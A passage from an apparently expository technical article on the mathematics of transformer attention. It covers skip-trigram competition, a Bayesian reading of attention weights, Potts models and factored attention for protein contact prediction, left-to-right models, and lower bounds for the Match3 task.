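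One of Elhage's co-authors replied publicly that this behaviour is competition between skip-trigrams. The co-author compared attention scores to how strongly proteins bind to one another. A protein that binds strongly can block a weaker one, but a table of binding strengths is still correct as long as one keeps the blocking in mind. The co-author conceded that they had not realised competition could produce behaviour like that in the four strings. They added that "independent", as a description of the skip-trigram models, referred to separate heads, not to skip-trigrams within a head.

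The two sides agree that the three kinds of table (token-pair, QK and OV), together with the softmax, fully determine what the model computes, and that a list of skip-trigrams with fixed effects doesn't. They disagree about how to get from the tables to an explanation. Shlegeris thinks interpretation has to take the data into account from the start, since the data determine which tokens appear together and compete for attention. The co-author worries more about explanations that hold only for a narrow kind of text, and recalled using only arithmetic expressions to study how a language model handled arithmetic. The neat partial explanations from that work failed on the full range of text, where the same components were often mainly doing other things.

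Experiments have not settled how much competition matters in practice. Shlegeris reported from an informal investigation that skip-trigrams and token pairs described trained one-layer language models fairly well but not excellently. If so, the skip-trigram tables are a useful first approximation, but it is unclear when their errors become important.

The disagreement affects research on how heads share work. In an earlier toy model from Anthropic, where Elhage and colleagues worked, several heads appeared to represent more skip-trigrams than they had room for, which is called attention superposition. Comments on *An OV Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* argue that a copying head and a head that subtracts copies can solve the task perfectly, and that treating one-layer models as sets of skip-trigrams had obscured this solution. Anthropic later made attention superposition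 a research priority, partly because of the toy model. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues describe what the company had tried since then and ask readers to treat the results as preliminary.

### Attention as a weighted average over possible sources

Attention weights are positive and sum to one, so they look like probabilities. Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, sets out what has to be true for them to be posterior probabilities, meaning probabilities updated on evidence by Bayes' rule. The account builds on earlier work, including a Gaussian model by Gabbur and colleagues. It assumes that exactly one position $J$ in the context is the source of the information that the current token needs. The query is the evidence about which position that is. If $j$ is the source, the query is a random vector that follows a normal distribution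 centred on the key $k_j$, with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. With a prior probability $\pi_j$ for each position, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(J=j \mid q) \;\propto\; \pi_j \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert q-k_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right) \;\propto\; \pi_j \exp\!\left(\frac{q\cdot k_j}{\sigma^2} - \frac{\lVert k_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The $\lVert q \rVert^2$ term cancels because it is the same for every position. To get the standard attention weights, Chedid sets $\sigma^2 = \sqrt{d_k}$ and needs one more assumption to remove the key-length term. Either all keys have the same length and all positions have the same prior, or the prior is proportional to $\exp(\lVert k_j\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)$, which favours long keys by the amount needed to cancel the term.

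The second assumption makes a big difference in the example of "referee blew the", where $d_k = 4$ and $\sigma^2 = 2$.

| | referee | blew | the |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared length of key | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Squared distance from query to key | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Posterior if all priors are equal | 0.422 | 0.422 | 0.155 |
| Actual attention weight | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Prior that makes the two agree | 0.576 | 0.212 | 0.212 |

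The keys of "referee" and "blew" are equally far from the query, so with equal priors both are equally likely to be the source. "Referee" gets more attention weight only because its key vector is longer. The weights can be read as posterior probabilities only if we assume that "referee" had the highest prior probability of being the source.

Such a prior exists for any set of keys, so Chedid's construction fits every softmax head, including heads that have learned nothing useful. The fit is therefore not evidence that a trained head performs Bayesian inference. Testing that would require specifying the source and the prior independently and then comparing them with the weights. The probabilities describe which position is the source, not which token comes next or how strongly two tokens depend on each other in language.

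The account gives a natural interpretation of competition. If only one position can be the source, evidence for B is also evidence against C. In the four-string example, a high score for B lowers the weight on C in this way, without any score between B and C. The assumption of a single source is less natural when several tokens are relevant at once, although a layer can use several heads, each with its own source.

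If we also assume that each value vector is the average of the information its position would supply as the source, the head's output is the posterior mean, the estimate with the lowest expected squared error. Chedid stresses that this doesn't guarantee good predictions. Extra log loss can arise because the head's output lacks information the prediction needs, or because later steps fail to use information the output contains.

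The four strings illustrate the second kind of loss. If one head gives equal weight to all three letters, with values of +1 for A and C, −1 for B and D, and 0 for Q, its output is 2/3 for AC, 0 for AD and BC, and −2/3 for BD. This output determines the right answer, which is F when the output is zero and T otherwise. But the unembedding can only multiply the output by a constant and add another, so it cannot favour T at both 2/3 and −2/3 while favouring F at 0. The lowest loss it can reach is 1 bit, all of it from this last step.

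## Direct dependence and indirect correlation between pairs of tokens

An attention head that links two tokens may have learned a direct dependence between them, or only a correlation that runs through other tokens. "Goal" and "referee", for example, were correlated across the news articles only because both depend on the topic. Biologists face the same ambiguity when they look for sites in a molecule that evolve together. As *Evolutionary conservation of RNA sequence and structure* explains, two sites that don't interact can still correlate because both interact with a third, and mutual information cannot distinguish this from a direct interaction. The statistical method biologists use to separate the two cases has the same mathematical form as a simplified attention layer.

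### A chain of three variables

The difference is easiest to see with numbers in place of words. Let $X_1$ be a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Let $X_2$ be 0.8 times $X_1$ plus independent noise, and let $X_3$ be 0.8 times $X_2$ plus new independent noise. Each noise term has variance 0.36, so every variable has variance 1. Neighbouring variables then have a correlation of 0.8, and $X_1$ and $X_3$ have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, although $X_1$ affects $X_3$ only through $X_2$.

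Someone who knows only $X_1$ should predict $0.64\,X_1$ for $X_3$, but if they also know $X_2$, they should predict $0.8\,X_2$ and give $X_1$ a coefficient of 0.

The general rule for such coefficients uses the covariance matrix $C$ of the known variables and the list $c$ of their covariances with the variable to predict. If the coefficients $w$ are the best possible, the prediction error is uncorrelated with every known variable, since otherwise a small change in $w$ would reduce it. This condition is $c - Cw = 0$, which gives inverse covariance times covariance:

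$$w = C^{-1}c = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix} 0.8 \\ 0.64 \end{pmatrix} = \frac{1}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix} 0.8 - 0.512 \\ 0.64 - 0.64 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first entry is for $X_2$ and the second for $X_1$. Multiplying by the inverse removes the part of each correlation that the other known variable accounts for, which for $X_1$ is all of it. The inverse of the covariance matrix of all three variables shows the direct links at once:

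$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 & 0.64 \\ 0.8 & 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.64 & 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 2.78 & -2.22 & 0 \\ -2.22 & 4.56 & -2.22 \\ 0 & -2.22 & 2.78 \end{pmatrix}$$

For Gaussian variables, a zero in this inverse means that the pair is conditionally independent given all the other variables.

Training can find these coefficients without inverting a matrix. Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, analyze a two-layer attention model whose weights depend only on position and do not pass through a softmax. On Gaussian data, with a slight penalty on large weights, the first layer's weights shrink to zero. The second layer's weights then change at the rate $c - Cw$, which is zero only at $w = C^{-1}c$. For the chain, starting from zero, this equation gives the following weights for predicting $X_3$:

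| Training time | Weight on $X_2$ | Weight on $X_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.79 | 0.01 |

At first the weights grow in proportion to the raw correlations. The weight on the far end peaks at about 0.27 and then falls as the weight on $X_2$ becomes dominant. If training stops early, the layer therefore appears to represent a direct link that doesn't exist.

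### The Potts model

Tokens are categories, so they need a different probability model. The Potts model, which comes from statistical physics, describes a sequence of $L$ positions, each holding one of $q$ types of token. Every position has its own preferences $b_i$ among the types, and every pair of positions has a table of couplings $J_{ij}$, with one entry for each combination of types:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_L) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\sum_i b_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}(x_i,x_j)\Big)$$

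The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities of all $q^L$ possible sequences sum to one. Since no term in the exponent involves more than two tokens, the interaction order of $\log p$ is at most two.

To find the probability of one token given all the others, we divide $p(x)$ by the sum of $p$ over every type that could stand at position $i$. The constant $Z$ and all terms that do not involve position $i$ appear in both numerator and denominator, so they cancel:

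$$p(x_i = a \mid x_{\text{rest}}) = \frac{\exp\big(b_i(a) + \sum_{j\neq i} J_{ij}(a,x_j)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(b_i(a') + \sum_{j\neq i} J_{ij}(a',x_j)\big)}$$

This is a softmax whose logits are sums with one term for each other token. If the whole table $J_{ij}$ is zero, $x_j$ drops out of the formula, so the two tokens are conditionally independent given the rest. A nonzero table can also leave the tokens without a direct link, because contributions that depend on only one of the two tokens could equally well belong to $b_i$ or $b_j$. Such contributions do not affect the interaction measure $\Delta$ applied to $J_{ij}$, and a direct link exists only if $\Delta$ is nonzero for some choice of types.

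A chain of three tokens, each either + or −, works much like the Gaussian chain. Let the coupling between neighbours be 1.10 (the logarithm of 3) if they match and −1.10 if they differ, with no coupling between the ends. Neighbours then match 90% of the time and the ends match 82% of the time. With + as 1 and − as −1, the correlations are again 0.8 between neighbours and 0.64 between the ends. Once the middle token is known, each end matches it with probability 90%, regardless of the other end.

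The harder task is to infer unknown couplings from a sample of sequences, which biologists call direct coupling analysis. Computing $Z$ is infeasible even for 20 positions and 20 types, because there are about $10^{26}$ possible sequences. The simplest approximation, according to *Elements of Coevolution in Biological Sequences* (2012), is to treat the couplings as minus the inverse of the covariance matrix. For the chain of + and − tokens, this gives a coupling of 2.22 between neighbours and 0 between the ends, so the links are in the right places but twice as strong as they should be.

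The pseudo-likelihood method also avoids $Z$, by replacing the probability of the whole sequence with the product of each position's conditional probability given all the others. It chooses the couplings that maximize this product. Each conditional probability needs a sum over only $q$ types. The method is statistically consistent: if the data come from a Potts model, the estimates converge to the true couplings as the sample grows. They converge because the true conditional probabilities minimize the expected loss at each position, and together these probabilities determine the couplings apart from the harmless contributions to $b_i$ and $b_j$.

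### Factored attention and masked training

Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2023), in *Mapping of attention mechanisms to a generalized Potts model*, connect this method to transformers. They consider couplings that split into two factors, $J_{ij}(a,b) = R_{ij}\,U(a,b)$. The number $R_{ij}$ is the strength of the link between two positions, and the table $U$ describes how well two types of token go together. Leaving out the preferences $b_i$, the conditional distribution becomes

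$$p(x_i = a \mid x_{\text{rest}}) = \text{softmax}_a\Big(\sum_{j\neq i} R_{ij}\,U(a,x_j)\Big)$$

Factored attention is a variant of attention in which the weights depend only on positions and the values only on token identity. One layer of it, with position $i$ hidden, gives

$$p(x_i = a \mid x_{\text{rest}}) = \text{softmax}_a\Big(\sum_j A_{ij}\,V(a,x_j)\Big), \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}$$

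where the score $s_{ij}$ is the same for every sequence. The two formulas agree if $A$ equals $R$ and $V$ equals $U$, up to a scale that can move from one to the other. The softmax inside $A$ causes little trouble. Its weights have to sum to one, but any surplus can go to the hidden position, whose value is zero. They also have to be positive, so a single head can match only links of one sign, with zeros approached as closely as one likes. Further heads with values of opposite sign can supply the rest.

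In factored attention, changing a token never changes a score, so tokens don't compete as they do in an ordinary softmax head. The logits are therefore sums of one term for each visible token, as in a Potts model. Factored attention thus can't solve the four-string task of the previous section, but it suits data that contain only pairwise links.

If masked training hides one token at a time and minimizes $-\log p(x_i \mid x_{\text{rest}})$, its loss summed over all positions is the negative log pseudo-likelihood. Rende and colleagues point out that a factored attention layer trained this way is therefore also consistent, meaning that it recovers the true couplings if it has enough data of the right form and training finds the best parameters.

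BERT's training, by contrast, hides several tokens at once. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) notes that BERT then treats the hidden tokens as independent of one another given the corrupted text. Sometimes the token that connects two others is also hidden, which makes their indirect correlation useful again. In the Gaussian chain, if both $X_2$ and $X_3$ are hidden, the best prediction of $X_3$ is $0.64\,X_1$. For a layer that has fixed weights, counts hidden inputs as zero and hides each variable 15% of the time, the best weights for predicting $X_3$ are 0.68 on $X_2$ and 0.18 on $X_1$, instead of the 0.8 and 0 that are best when only $X_3$ is hidden. A more flexible model could avoid this compromise by detecting hidden inputs and changing its weights.

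### One factored layer against standard transformers

To test the theory, Rende and colleagues generated 3,000 sequences from a known Potts model with 20 positions and 20 types of token. They set each link $R_{ij}$ to 0 or 1, drew the entries of $U$ at random, and adjusted the strength of the couplings so that two sequences differed at about 30% of positions on average, as in typical protein families. They then trained three models to fill in hidden tokens. Because they knew the true distribution, they could compute the lowest loss any model could reach.

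| Model | Loss on new sequences | Attention map compared with the true links |
|---|---|---|
| One factored attention layer | Reaches the optimum | Matches |
| One standard transformer layer | Stays above the optimum | Matches partly |
| Three standard transformer layers | Closer to the optimum than one layer | No single map to compare |

The standard layers each had one attention head and a feed-forward network, so the factored layer did better with a much simpler design. Three standard layers predicted better than one, but they passed information through several nonlinear steps, which can't easily be collapsed into one map of links. Rende and colleagues averaged the attention maps of the last two layers to produce a map they could display.

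This tests whether attention can learn pairwise links from data that contains nothing else, and the factored layer had an advantage because it matched the data's structure exactly. One layer would not be enough for more complex data. Rende and colleagues later stacked factored layers to generate "clones" of text that keep interactions only up to a chosen order.

Consistency also doesn't establish how much data is enough. Rende and colleagues calculated this for a Gaussian version of the problem with long sequences. When the layer has few training sequences, adding more can make its predictions worse. The loss peaks when the number of sequences equals the number of positions, which is the most sequences the layer can fit perfectly, and then falls. Simulations with the Potts data showed a similar peak, but at a larger number of sequences.

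### Why mixing position and content hurts here

A standard transformer adds position vectors to token embeddings, so position and content both affect the keys and the values. Rende and colleagues varied this mixing with a number $a$. Each key came from the position vector plus $a$ times the token embedding, and each value from the token embedding plus $a$ times the position vector. Lowering $a$ reduced the loss, which was lowest at $a = 0$, where the keys depend only on position and the values only on content.

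In these data, the strength of a link depends only on the two positions. Suppose a hidden token has equally strong links to two others, so that each should receive a weight of 0.5. If content affects the keys and the content of one token raises its score by 1, its weight rises to 0.73 and the other's falls to 0.27. Both weights are now wrong for this sequence, and the second is wrong only because the first token's score changed, although the second link does not depend on that token. The layer has created an interaction among three tokens that the data do not contain, and the model has to learn to suppress such effects from a limited sample.

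The model's small size probably made this harder. The standard layers represented each position with a vector of only 20 numbers, which had to record both which of 20 types was present and which of 20 positions it occupied. A key matrix cannot easily extract all the position information from such a vector while ignoring the type.

Mixing is not always a mistake. In the sentence about the chicken, "it" is linked to "chicken" because of what the words are, and the link would remain if an adverb were inserted between them. A table of links between fixed positions would not capture it. Factored attention is therefore best suited to sequences in which each position always has the same role.

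### Protein contacts as a test on real couplings

Families of related proteins come close to this ideal. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which correspond to tokens and come in 20 types. The chain folds, so amino acids far apart along it can touch. If a mutation changes one of a touching pair, a compensating change in the other often preserves the fold, and over evolution the two positions become correlated. Biologists line up thousands of related sequences so that each column corresponds to the same place in the folded protein. Structures determined in the laboratory show which positions touch, so the inferred links can be checked independently, which is rarely possible for text.

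Pseudo-likelihood worked well on this problem before transformers existed. *Improved contact prediction in proteins* (Ekeberg, Lövkvist and colleagues, 2012) used it to fit Potts models with 21 types (the amino acids and a gap symbol), and predicted contacts significantly better than earlier methods based on mean-field approximations. Part of the gain came from scoring the strength of each coupling better.

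*Interpreting Potts and Transformer Protein Models Through the Lens of Simplified Attention* (Bhattacharya, Thomas and colleagues, 2022) compared Potts models with factored attention on 748 protein families. For a protein with $L$ positions, it measured the share of real contacts among the $L$ strongest predicted links between positions at least six apart. The median share was 47% for Potts models, 46% for factored attention, and 48% for ProtBERT-BFD, a large transformer trained on a whole protein database. A single layer of standard attention did worse than the others for both small and large families, in line with the result on artificial data.

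The comparison penalizes the single standard layer, because Bhattacharya and colleagues computed its attention map from positions alone, which leaves out anything the layer had stored in its responses to content. It favours ProtBERT-BFD, because they used known structures to choose the six of its 480 heads that best predicted contacts. The figures of under 50% also show that contacts are an imperfect stand-in for couplings, so similar scores do not prove that two models have found the same couplings.

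A second experiment gave more direct support for separating position from content. Bhattacharya and colleagues trained factored attention on one family, froze its value tables, and trained only the position-dependent parts on the other 747 families. Precision fell by more than 0.05 in only six of them. Amino acid pairings are apparently much the same across families, though the linked positions differ. Sharing the tables also saves parameters. Potts models for all the families needed 12 billion parameters, while factored attention with 256 heads needed 3.2 billion.

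Both kinds of model predicted contacts only slightly better with pseudo-likelihood than with BERT-style masking, which hides several amino acids at once. This may be because contact prediction uses only the ranking of the weights. In the Gaussian chain, the weights of 0.68 and 0.18 are wrong as estimates, but they still rank the direct link above the indirect one.

These contact maps came from the full couplings, which combine attention weights and values. In *Direct coupling analysis and the attention mechanism*, Caredda and Pagnani (2025) used only the attention weights, averaged over all heads, and obtained contact maps for nine families that were about as accurate as those from the full couplings. Their models had at most about a fifth as many parameters as the corresponding Potts models. Caredda and Pagnani combined 20 training runs per family because separate runs reached somewhat different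 solutions. The guarantee of consistency assumes that training finds the best solution, which is harder with factored attention than with a Potts model because the factored attention loss has many local optima.

### What large protein models have learned

Researchers can also extract contacts from transformers that are trained on millions of unrelated proteins and process one sequence at a time, without an alignment. One method, the Categorical Jacobian, replaces each amino acid in turn with every alternative and records how the predictions at all other positions change. This is the test for conditional dependence from the first section.

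Thorstenson (2026), in *Protein contacts are already in the attention*, compared the Categorical Jacobian with averaging the attention maps of ten heads in the 650-million-parameter version of ESM-2, a masked protein model. The heads were chosen using ten proteins of known structure. On 29 proteins that were unlikely to resemble the model's training data, 45.9% of the strongest long-range links in the averaged maps were real contacts, compared with 36.9% for the Categorical Jacobian. Both methods scored 30 to 36 percentage points lower on these proteins than on an older benchmark, which suggests that overlap with the training data had inflated earlier results. In this model, a few heads hold much of the information about which positions are linked, but finding them requires some known structures. A later section discusses whether attention weights reveal links in general.

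Accurate contact predictions also don't show how the model arrives at them. In *Protein Language Models Fail To Capture Contact Predictions Under Invariant Relabeling*, Batra and Keluskar (2026) randomly renamed the 20 amino acids, using the same renaming for every sequence in a family. This preserves all correlations between columns, so a Potts model fitted to the renamed sequences predicts the same contacts. ESM-2, however, kept only 1.5% of its original predictions, averaged over nine proteins. It kept 65.5% when the renaming swapped amino acids only within groups with similar chemistry.

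The number of changes does not explain the collapse. On one protein, cytochrome c, renaming amino acids within groups changed 76 of 104 positions and preserved 70% of the predicted contacts, whereas random substitutions at the same 76 positions preserved 1%. Batra and Keluskar conclude that these models rely on amino acid identities and do not infer contacts from correlations alone.

For ESM-2, this conclusion is compatible with couplings stored during training. A Potts model covers a single family, but ESM-2 has to identify the family from one sequence, and the renaming would prevent that even if the model had stored the right couplings for every family. This explains the MSA Transformer result less well, because that model receives the whole alignment as input. The correlations are still available to it after the renaming, yet it kept only 14.7% of its predictions. It therefore does not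 perform the same calculation as a Potts model, which does not depend on which letters represent the amino acids.

### Why left-to-right models do not isolate direct links

All these methods condition on tokens from both sides. Most large language models condition only on earlier tokens, which changes the meaning of their parameters. Suppose the two ends of the Gaussian chain come first and the middle variable last. A left-to-right model then has to predict $X_3$ from $X_1$ alone, so its best coefficient is 0.64, although the two have no direct link. It then predicts $X_2$ from both ends, with coefficients of 0.49 each. If the variables come in their original order, the model predicts $X_3$ from both $X_1$ and $X_2$, and the coefficient on $X_1$ is 0, even though the joint distribution is the same.

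The model with a coefficient of 0.64 is correct. In its joint log-probability for the three variables, the first prediction contributes $+1.08\,X_1X_3$ and the second contributes $-1.08\,X_1X_3$. These terms cancel, so the sum correctly has no term linking $X_1$ and $X_3$. No single coefficient shows that a direct link is absent, because that is a property of the whole distribution.

Trinquier, Uguzzoni and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient generative modeling of protein sequences using simple autoregressive models*, ran into this problem with a left-to-right version of the Potts model. Their formula for each position is the Potts conditional with the sum limited to earlier positions. The model has as many parameters as a Potts model and reproduces the statistics of protein families about as well, but they warn that its couplings cannot be interpreted as direct links. They also found that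 the order of the positions affects the model's fit, and they put the positions that vary least first.

The direct links can still be recovered from the probabilities of complete sequences. Trinquier and colleagues changed two amino acids separately and then together, and measured how much the effect of the double change differed from the sum of the single effects. This difference is the interaction measure $\Delta$ applied to the log-probability of the entire sequence. The resulting contact maps were very similar to those of a Potts model but had slightly more false contacts. Caredda and Pagnani used the same procedure for a left-to-right version of factored attention, and found that this version needed larger protein families than the two-sided one to work well.

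In large left-to-right models, the simpler methods mostly fail. Thorstenson tested two such protein models from the ProGen2 series. In the larger one, the best attention head reached a precision of 19%, compared with 68% for the best head of ESM-2 on the same benchmark, and averaging several heads lowered precision. A version of the Categorical Jacobian that measures changes in the model's internal vectors reached only 6%. The models differ in more than direction, so Thorstenson does not claim that left-to-right training is the cause. Neither method measures how changing two tokens together affects the probability of a complete sequence, which is where the direct links would be expected to appear.

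Predicting from left to right can turn pairwise links into interactions among the earlier tokens. Suppose that four tokens, each + or −, have no direct links to one another, but each matches a fifth token with probability 90%, and the fifth comes last. A Potts model needs only four couplings to represent this. A masked model that sees the fifth token can predict the fourth from it alone, but a left-to-right model has to infer the fifth from the first three. If two of those are + and one is −, the fourth is + with probability 82%, a log-odds of 1.52. If each token added or subtracted a fixed amount of log-odds, three + tokens would give three times that value, or a probability of 99.0%. The correct probability is 89.9%, because once the earlier tokens agree, further agreement adds little information about the fifth. A sum of separate effects from the earlier tokens therefore cannot predict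 the fourth correctly.

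## Detecting relations that hold only among three or more tokens

A left-to-right model sometimes has to combine several earlier tokens because a later one is still missing. Other relations involve three tokens even when the whole text is visible. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2023), in *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers*, study such relations with two tasks that differ only in how many tokens make a match. The tokens are whole numbers, and a match is a set of numbers whose sum is a multiple of some fixed number $M$:

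$$\text{Match2}(X)_i = 1 \;\text{ if }\; x_i + x_j \equiv 0 \pmod M \;\text{ for some } j$$

$$\text{Match3}(X)_i = 1 \;\text{ if }\; x_i + x_j + x_k \equiv 0 \pmod M \;\text{ for some } j, k$$

Otherwise the output at position $i$ is 0. With $M = 10$, the sequence 1, 2, 7, 3 gives these answers:

| Token | 1 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Match3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

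The 7 and the 3 form a pair, and 1, 2 and 7 form a triple. If we replace the 2 with a 5, all four numbers are odd, so no three of them can sum to a multiple of 10, and every Match3 output becomes 0. When the numbers are random, knowing two members of a candidate triple doesn't help predict whether it is a match, just as knowing one letter didn't help in the four-string example.

The formulas allow counting the same token twice, which would let a 5 match itself. The answers in the table are the same either way, but the proof about Match3 below works only if the three tokens are distinct, so we assume they are.

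### How one head solves Match2

Sanford and colleagues place each number on a circle, at the angle $\theta = 2\pi x / M$. Two numbers sum to a multiple of $M$ exactly when the cosine of the sum of their angles is 1. That cosine is a dot product, because $\cos(\theta_i + \theta_j) = \cos\theta_i \cos\theta_j - \sin\theta_i \sin\theta_j$. A feed-forward layer can compute the sines and cosines before attention begins, and the head then uses

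$$q_i = c\,(\cos\theta_i,\; \sin\theta_i,\; 1), \qquad k_j = (\cos\theta_j,\; -\sin\theta_j,\; 0)$$

The third dimension is for a blank token at the end of the sequence, whose key is (0, 0, 1). Its score is always $c$, the same as a perfect match. The blank has a value of 0 and every number has a value of 1, so the head's output is the share of attention that falls on numbers. When $c$ is large, this share is close to 0 if a token has no match and at least about 1/2 if it has one or more.

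With $c = 30$, the outputs for 1, 2, 7, 3 are 0.000, 0.003, 0.501 and 0.500. The output for 2 is 0.003 because 2 and 7 nearly satisfy the relation. Their sum of 9 gives a score of 24.3 instead of 30. A second feed-forward layer turns outputs below 1/6 into 0 and outputs above 1/3 into 1.

Three dimensions are enough for any $M$ and any sequence length. Near misses get closer as $M$ grows, so $c$ has to grow too. Sanford and colleagues set it to $M^2 \log(6N)$ for a sequence of $N$ numbers. Linear attention would need $M$ dimensions to reproduce the table of correct matches, as it did for exact copies of a token.

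### Why one layer is not enough for Match3

For Match3, Sanford and colleagues prove a lower bound on the size of a single layer. Let the layer have $H$ heads of embedding dimension $m$, and let it store each number with $p$ bits. There is a constant $\kappa > 0$ such that, for all sufficiently large $N$ and any $M \ge N+1$, no layer with

$$m\,p\,H \;\le\; \frac{\kappa N}{\log\log N}$$

gives the right answer on every sequence of $N$ numbers. The double logarithm grows so slowly that the required size is almost proportional to the length of the sequence. The bound holds even if the feed-forward layers before and after attention can compute any function of the vector at a single position, and it rests on no unproved assumption.

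The proof turns the layer into a way for two people to communicate. Alice and Bob each hold a list of $n$ bits, and they want to know whether both lists have a 1 in any of the same positions. Yao proved in 1979 that any deterministic method that is always correct requires them to exchange at least $n$ bits in the worst case.

Sanford and colleagues encode the two lists as a Match3 sequence that starts with 0. Take $n = 3$ and $M = 10$. Alice writes 2, 3 and 4 in her three places, but replaces the number with a 1 wherever her bit is 0. Bob does the same with 8, 7 and 6. If Alice's bits are 1, 0, 1 and Bob's are 0, 1, 1, the sequence is

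0, 2, 1, 4, 1, 7, 6

The 0 at the start belongs to a triple only if Alice and Bob both have a 1 in the same place. In this example, they both have a 1 in the third place, and the triple is 0 + 4 + 6 = 10.

The two parties could get the answer from a layer that solves Match3. Both know all the layer's parameters and that the input starts with 0, so both know the query at the first position.

1. For each head, Alice adds up the exponentiated scores of her tokens and sends Bob the logarithm.
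2. Bob adds the scores of his own tokens, which completes the softmax denominator, and sends the result back.
3. Alice computes her tokens' share of the weighted sum of values, which is $m$ numbers per head, and sends it to Bob.
4. Bob adds his own share and applies the final feed-forward layer, whose output at the opening 0 is the answer.

The messages take on the order of $mpH \log\log N$ bits, where the $\log\log N$ factor allows for rounding. Since Alice and Bob need at least $n = (N-1)/2$ bits, $mpH$ cannot be much smaller than $N$. The same argument does not give this limit for Match2, because the opening token alone determines which number would complete a match. Each person can check their own tokens, and one bit of communication is then enough.

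The bound matters only for long sequences. With the original transformer's eight heads of length 64 and 16-bit numbers, Alice's message in step 3 would take 8,192 bits, so the argument leads to a contradiction only if the sequence is longer than about 16,000 tokens. The bound also rules out only layers that are right on every sequence, not those that are right on nearly all of them.

If numbers could have infinitely many digits, Alice could pack all her bits into one number and the argument would fail. *Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Urrutia and colleagues, 2025) covers this case with a different method, similar to the one in Kozachinskiy's earlier note. Suppose exactly one of Alice's $n$ bits is 1. Bob can then choose his bits to produce any pattern of answers across the $n$ possible positions of that 1. But his tokens influence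 each head only through one partial denominator and one partial sum of values. A formula of limited size that depends on so few numbers can't produce every pattern once $n$ is large, however many digits the numbers have.

It follows that the embedding dimension, the number of heads or the size of the output feed-forward network must grow at least as fast as some power of $N$. This result by Kozachinskiy and colleagues allows unlimited precision but counts the size of the feed-forward network, while the earlier bound by Sanford and colleagues limits the precision but allows any feed-forward layer.

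### What more layers add

Two layers can handle every sequence used in the communication proof. In 0, 2, 1, 4, 1, 7, 6, the first layer can run Match2 and mark the 4 and the 6 as a pair. The second layer can then check, from the opening 0, whether any of Alice's tokens is marked. One head of fixed dimension per layer is enough, so the proof cannot extend to two layers without harder sequences. *InfoFlow* (2026) proves a similar gap for the task of finding the smallest value of a certain function of two tokens over all pairs in a sequence. This is hard for one layer, but two layers with one six-dimensional head each can approximate it to any accuracy.

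Sanford and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that even in deeper models, computing the general form of Match3 requires at least one of the number of heads $H$, the depth $D$, the embedding dimension $m$ or the precision $p$ to grow as a power of $N$. They argue informally from an input of random numbers that contains one hidden triple. A head can bring a position information about roughly $mp$ more tokens, so after $D$ layers each position has information about at most $mpHD$ tokens. Unless $mpHD$ reaches about $\sqrt{N}$, probably no position has received information about two members of the triple.

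This argument assumes without proof that positions collect tokens regardless of which ones form the triple. A proof would have to show that early layers can't compute information that helps later layers choose which tokens to collect. The best construction Sanford and colleagues give is also far from the conjectured limit. It uses one head per layer to check all pairs a few at a time, and needs $mD$ on the order of $N^2$.

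Later work has sometimes overstated what they proved. *Fast and Simplex* (Roy, Chou and colleagues, 2025) credits them with showing that ordinary attention needs exponentially many layers for Match3. The original paper contains no such proof, and its construction contradicts the claim because it needs only about $N^2$ layers.

Kozachinskiy and colleagues describe another task for which no fixed number of layers seems to be enough, although this too is unproved. It resembles asking whether Anna knows someone who knows Ben, given a list of who knows whom. The model has to search many candidates for a person who fits both conditions. Two layers can solve function composition, as in the question about Anna's boss, which is easier because each person has only one boss.

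Text often contains clues about which tokens belong together, which Match3 inputs lack. Sanford and colleagues show that two layers of dimension 3 are enough if the other two members of the triple are always next to each other. In 1, 2, 7, 3, the first layer can store the sum of 2 and 7 at the position of the 2, and the second can match the 1 with that 9. If all three members lie within $K$ positions of one another, a single layer with a dimension on the order of $K \log N$ can copy the neighbourhood to each position, where a feed-forward layer checks every triple.

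Sanford and colleagues expect language to be more like these easier versions of Match3. A model can link a subject, a verb and an object by joining two of them first and then adding the third, and the three are usually close together. They therefore doubt that language modelling requires the general form of Match3, but they leave this for others to test. Their proofs do not cover how many tokens interact in a trained model's predictions.

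### What feed-forward layers add

Since the one-layer bound allows any feed-forward layer, the obstacle is how much information attention can bring to one position. Combining what has arrived there is easier. If $a$ and $b$ are each +1 or −1, for example, two ordinary feed-forward units can compute their product:

$$ab = \max(0,\, a+b) + \max(0,\, -a-b) - 1$$

But how $a$ and $b$ interact depends on which inputs occur, so it cannot be read from the weights alone. The formula equals the product $ab$ when $a$ and $b$ are each +1 or −1, but for $a = b = 3$ it gives 5 instead of 9. If a third input also feeds the two units, it shifts the point at which they switch on, which changes how $a$ and $b$ interact.

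A bilinear layer avoids this problem. It has no threshold, and each of its units multiplies two weighted sums of the inputs. With weights $w_h$ and $u_h$ for unit $h$, and $P_{kh}$ for that unit's effect on output $k$, the layer computes

$$y_k = \sum_h P_{kh}\,(w_h \cdot x)(u_h \cdot x) = \sum_{i,j} B^{k}_{ij}\, x_i x_j, \qquad B^{k}_{ij} = \sum_h P_{kh}\, w_{hi}\, u_{hj}$$

The table $B^k$ follows from the weights alone, with no need to run the model. For two different inputs, the interaction measure $\Delta$ from the first section becomes

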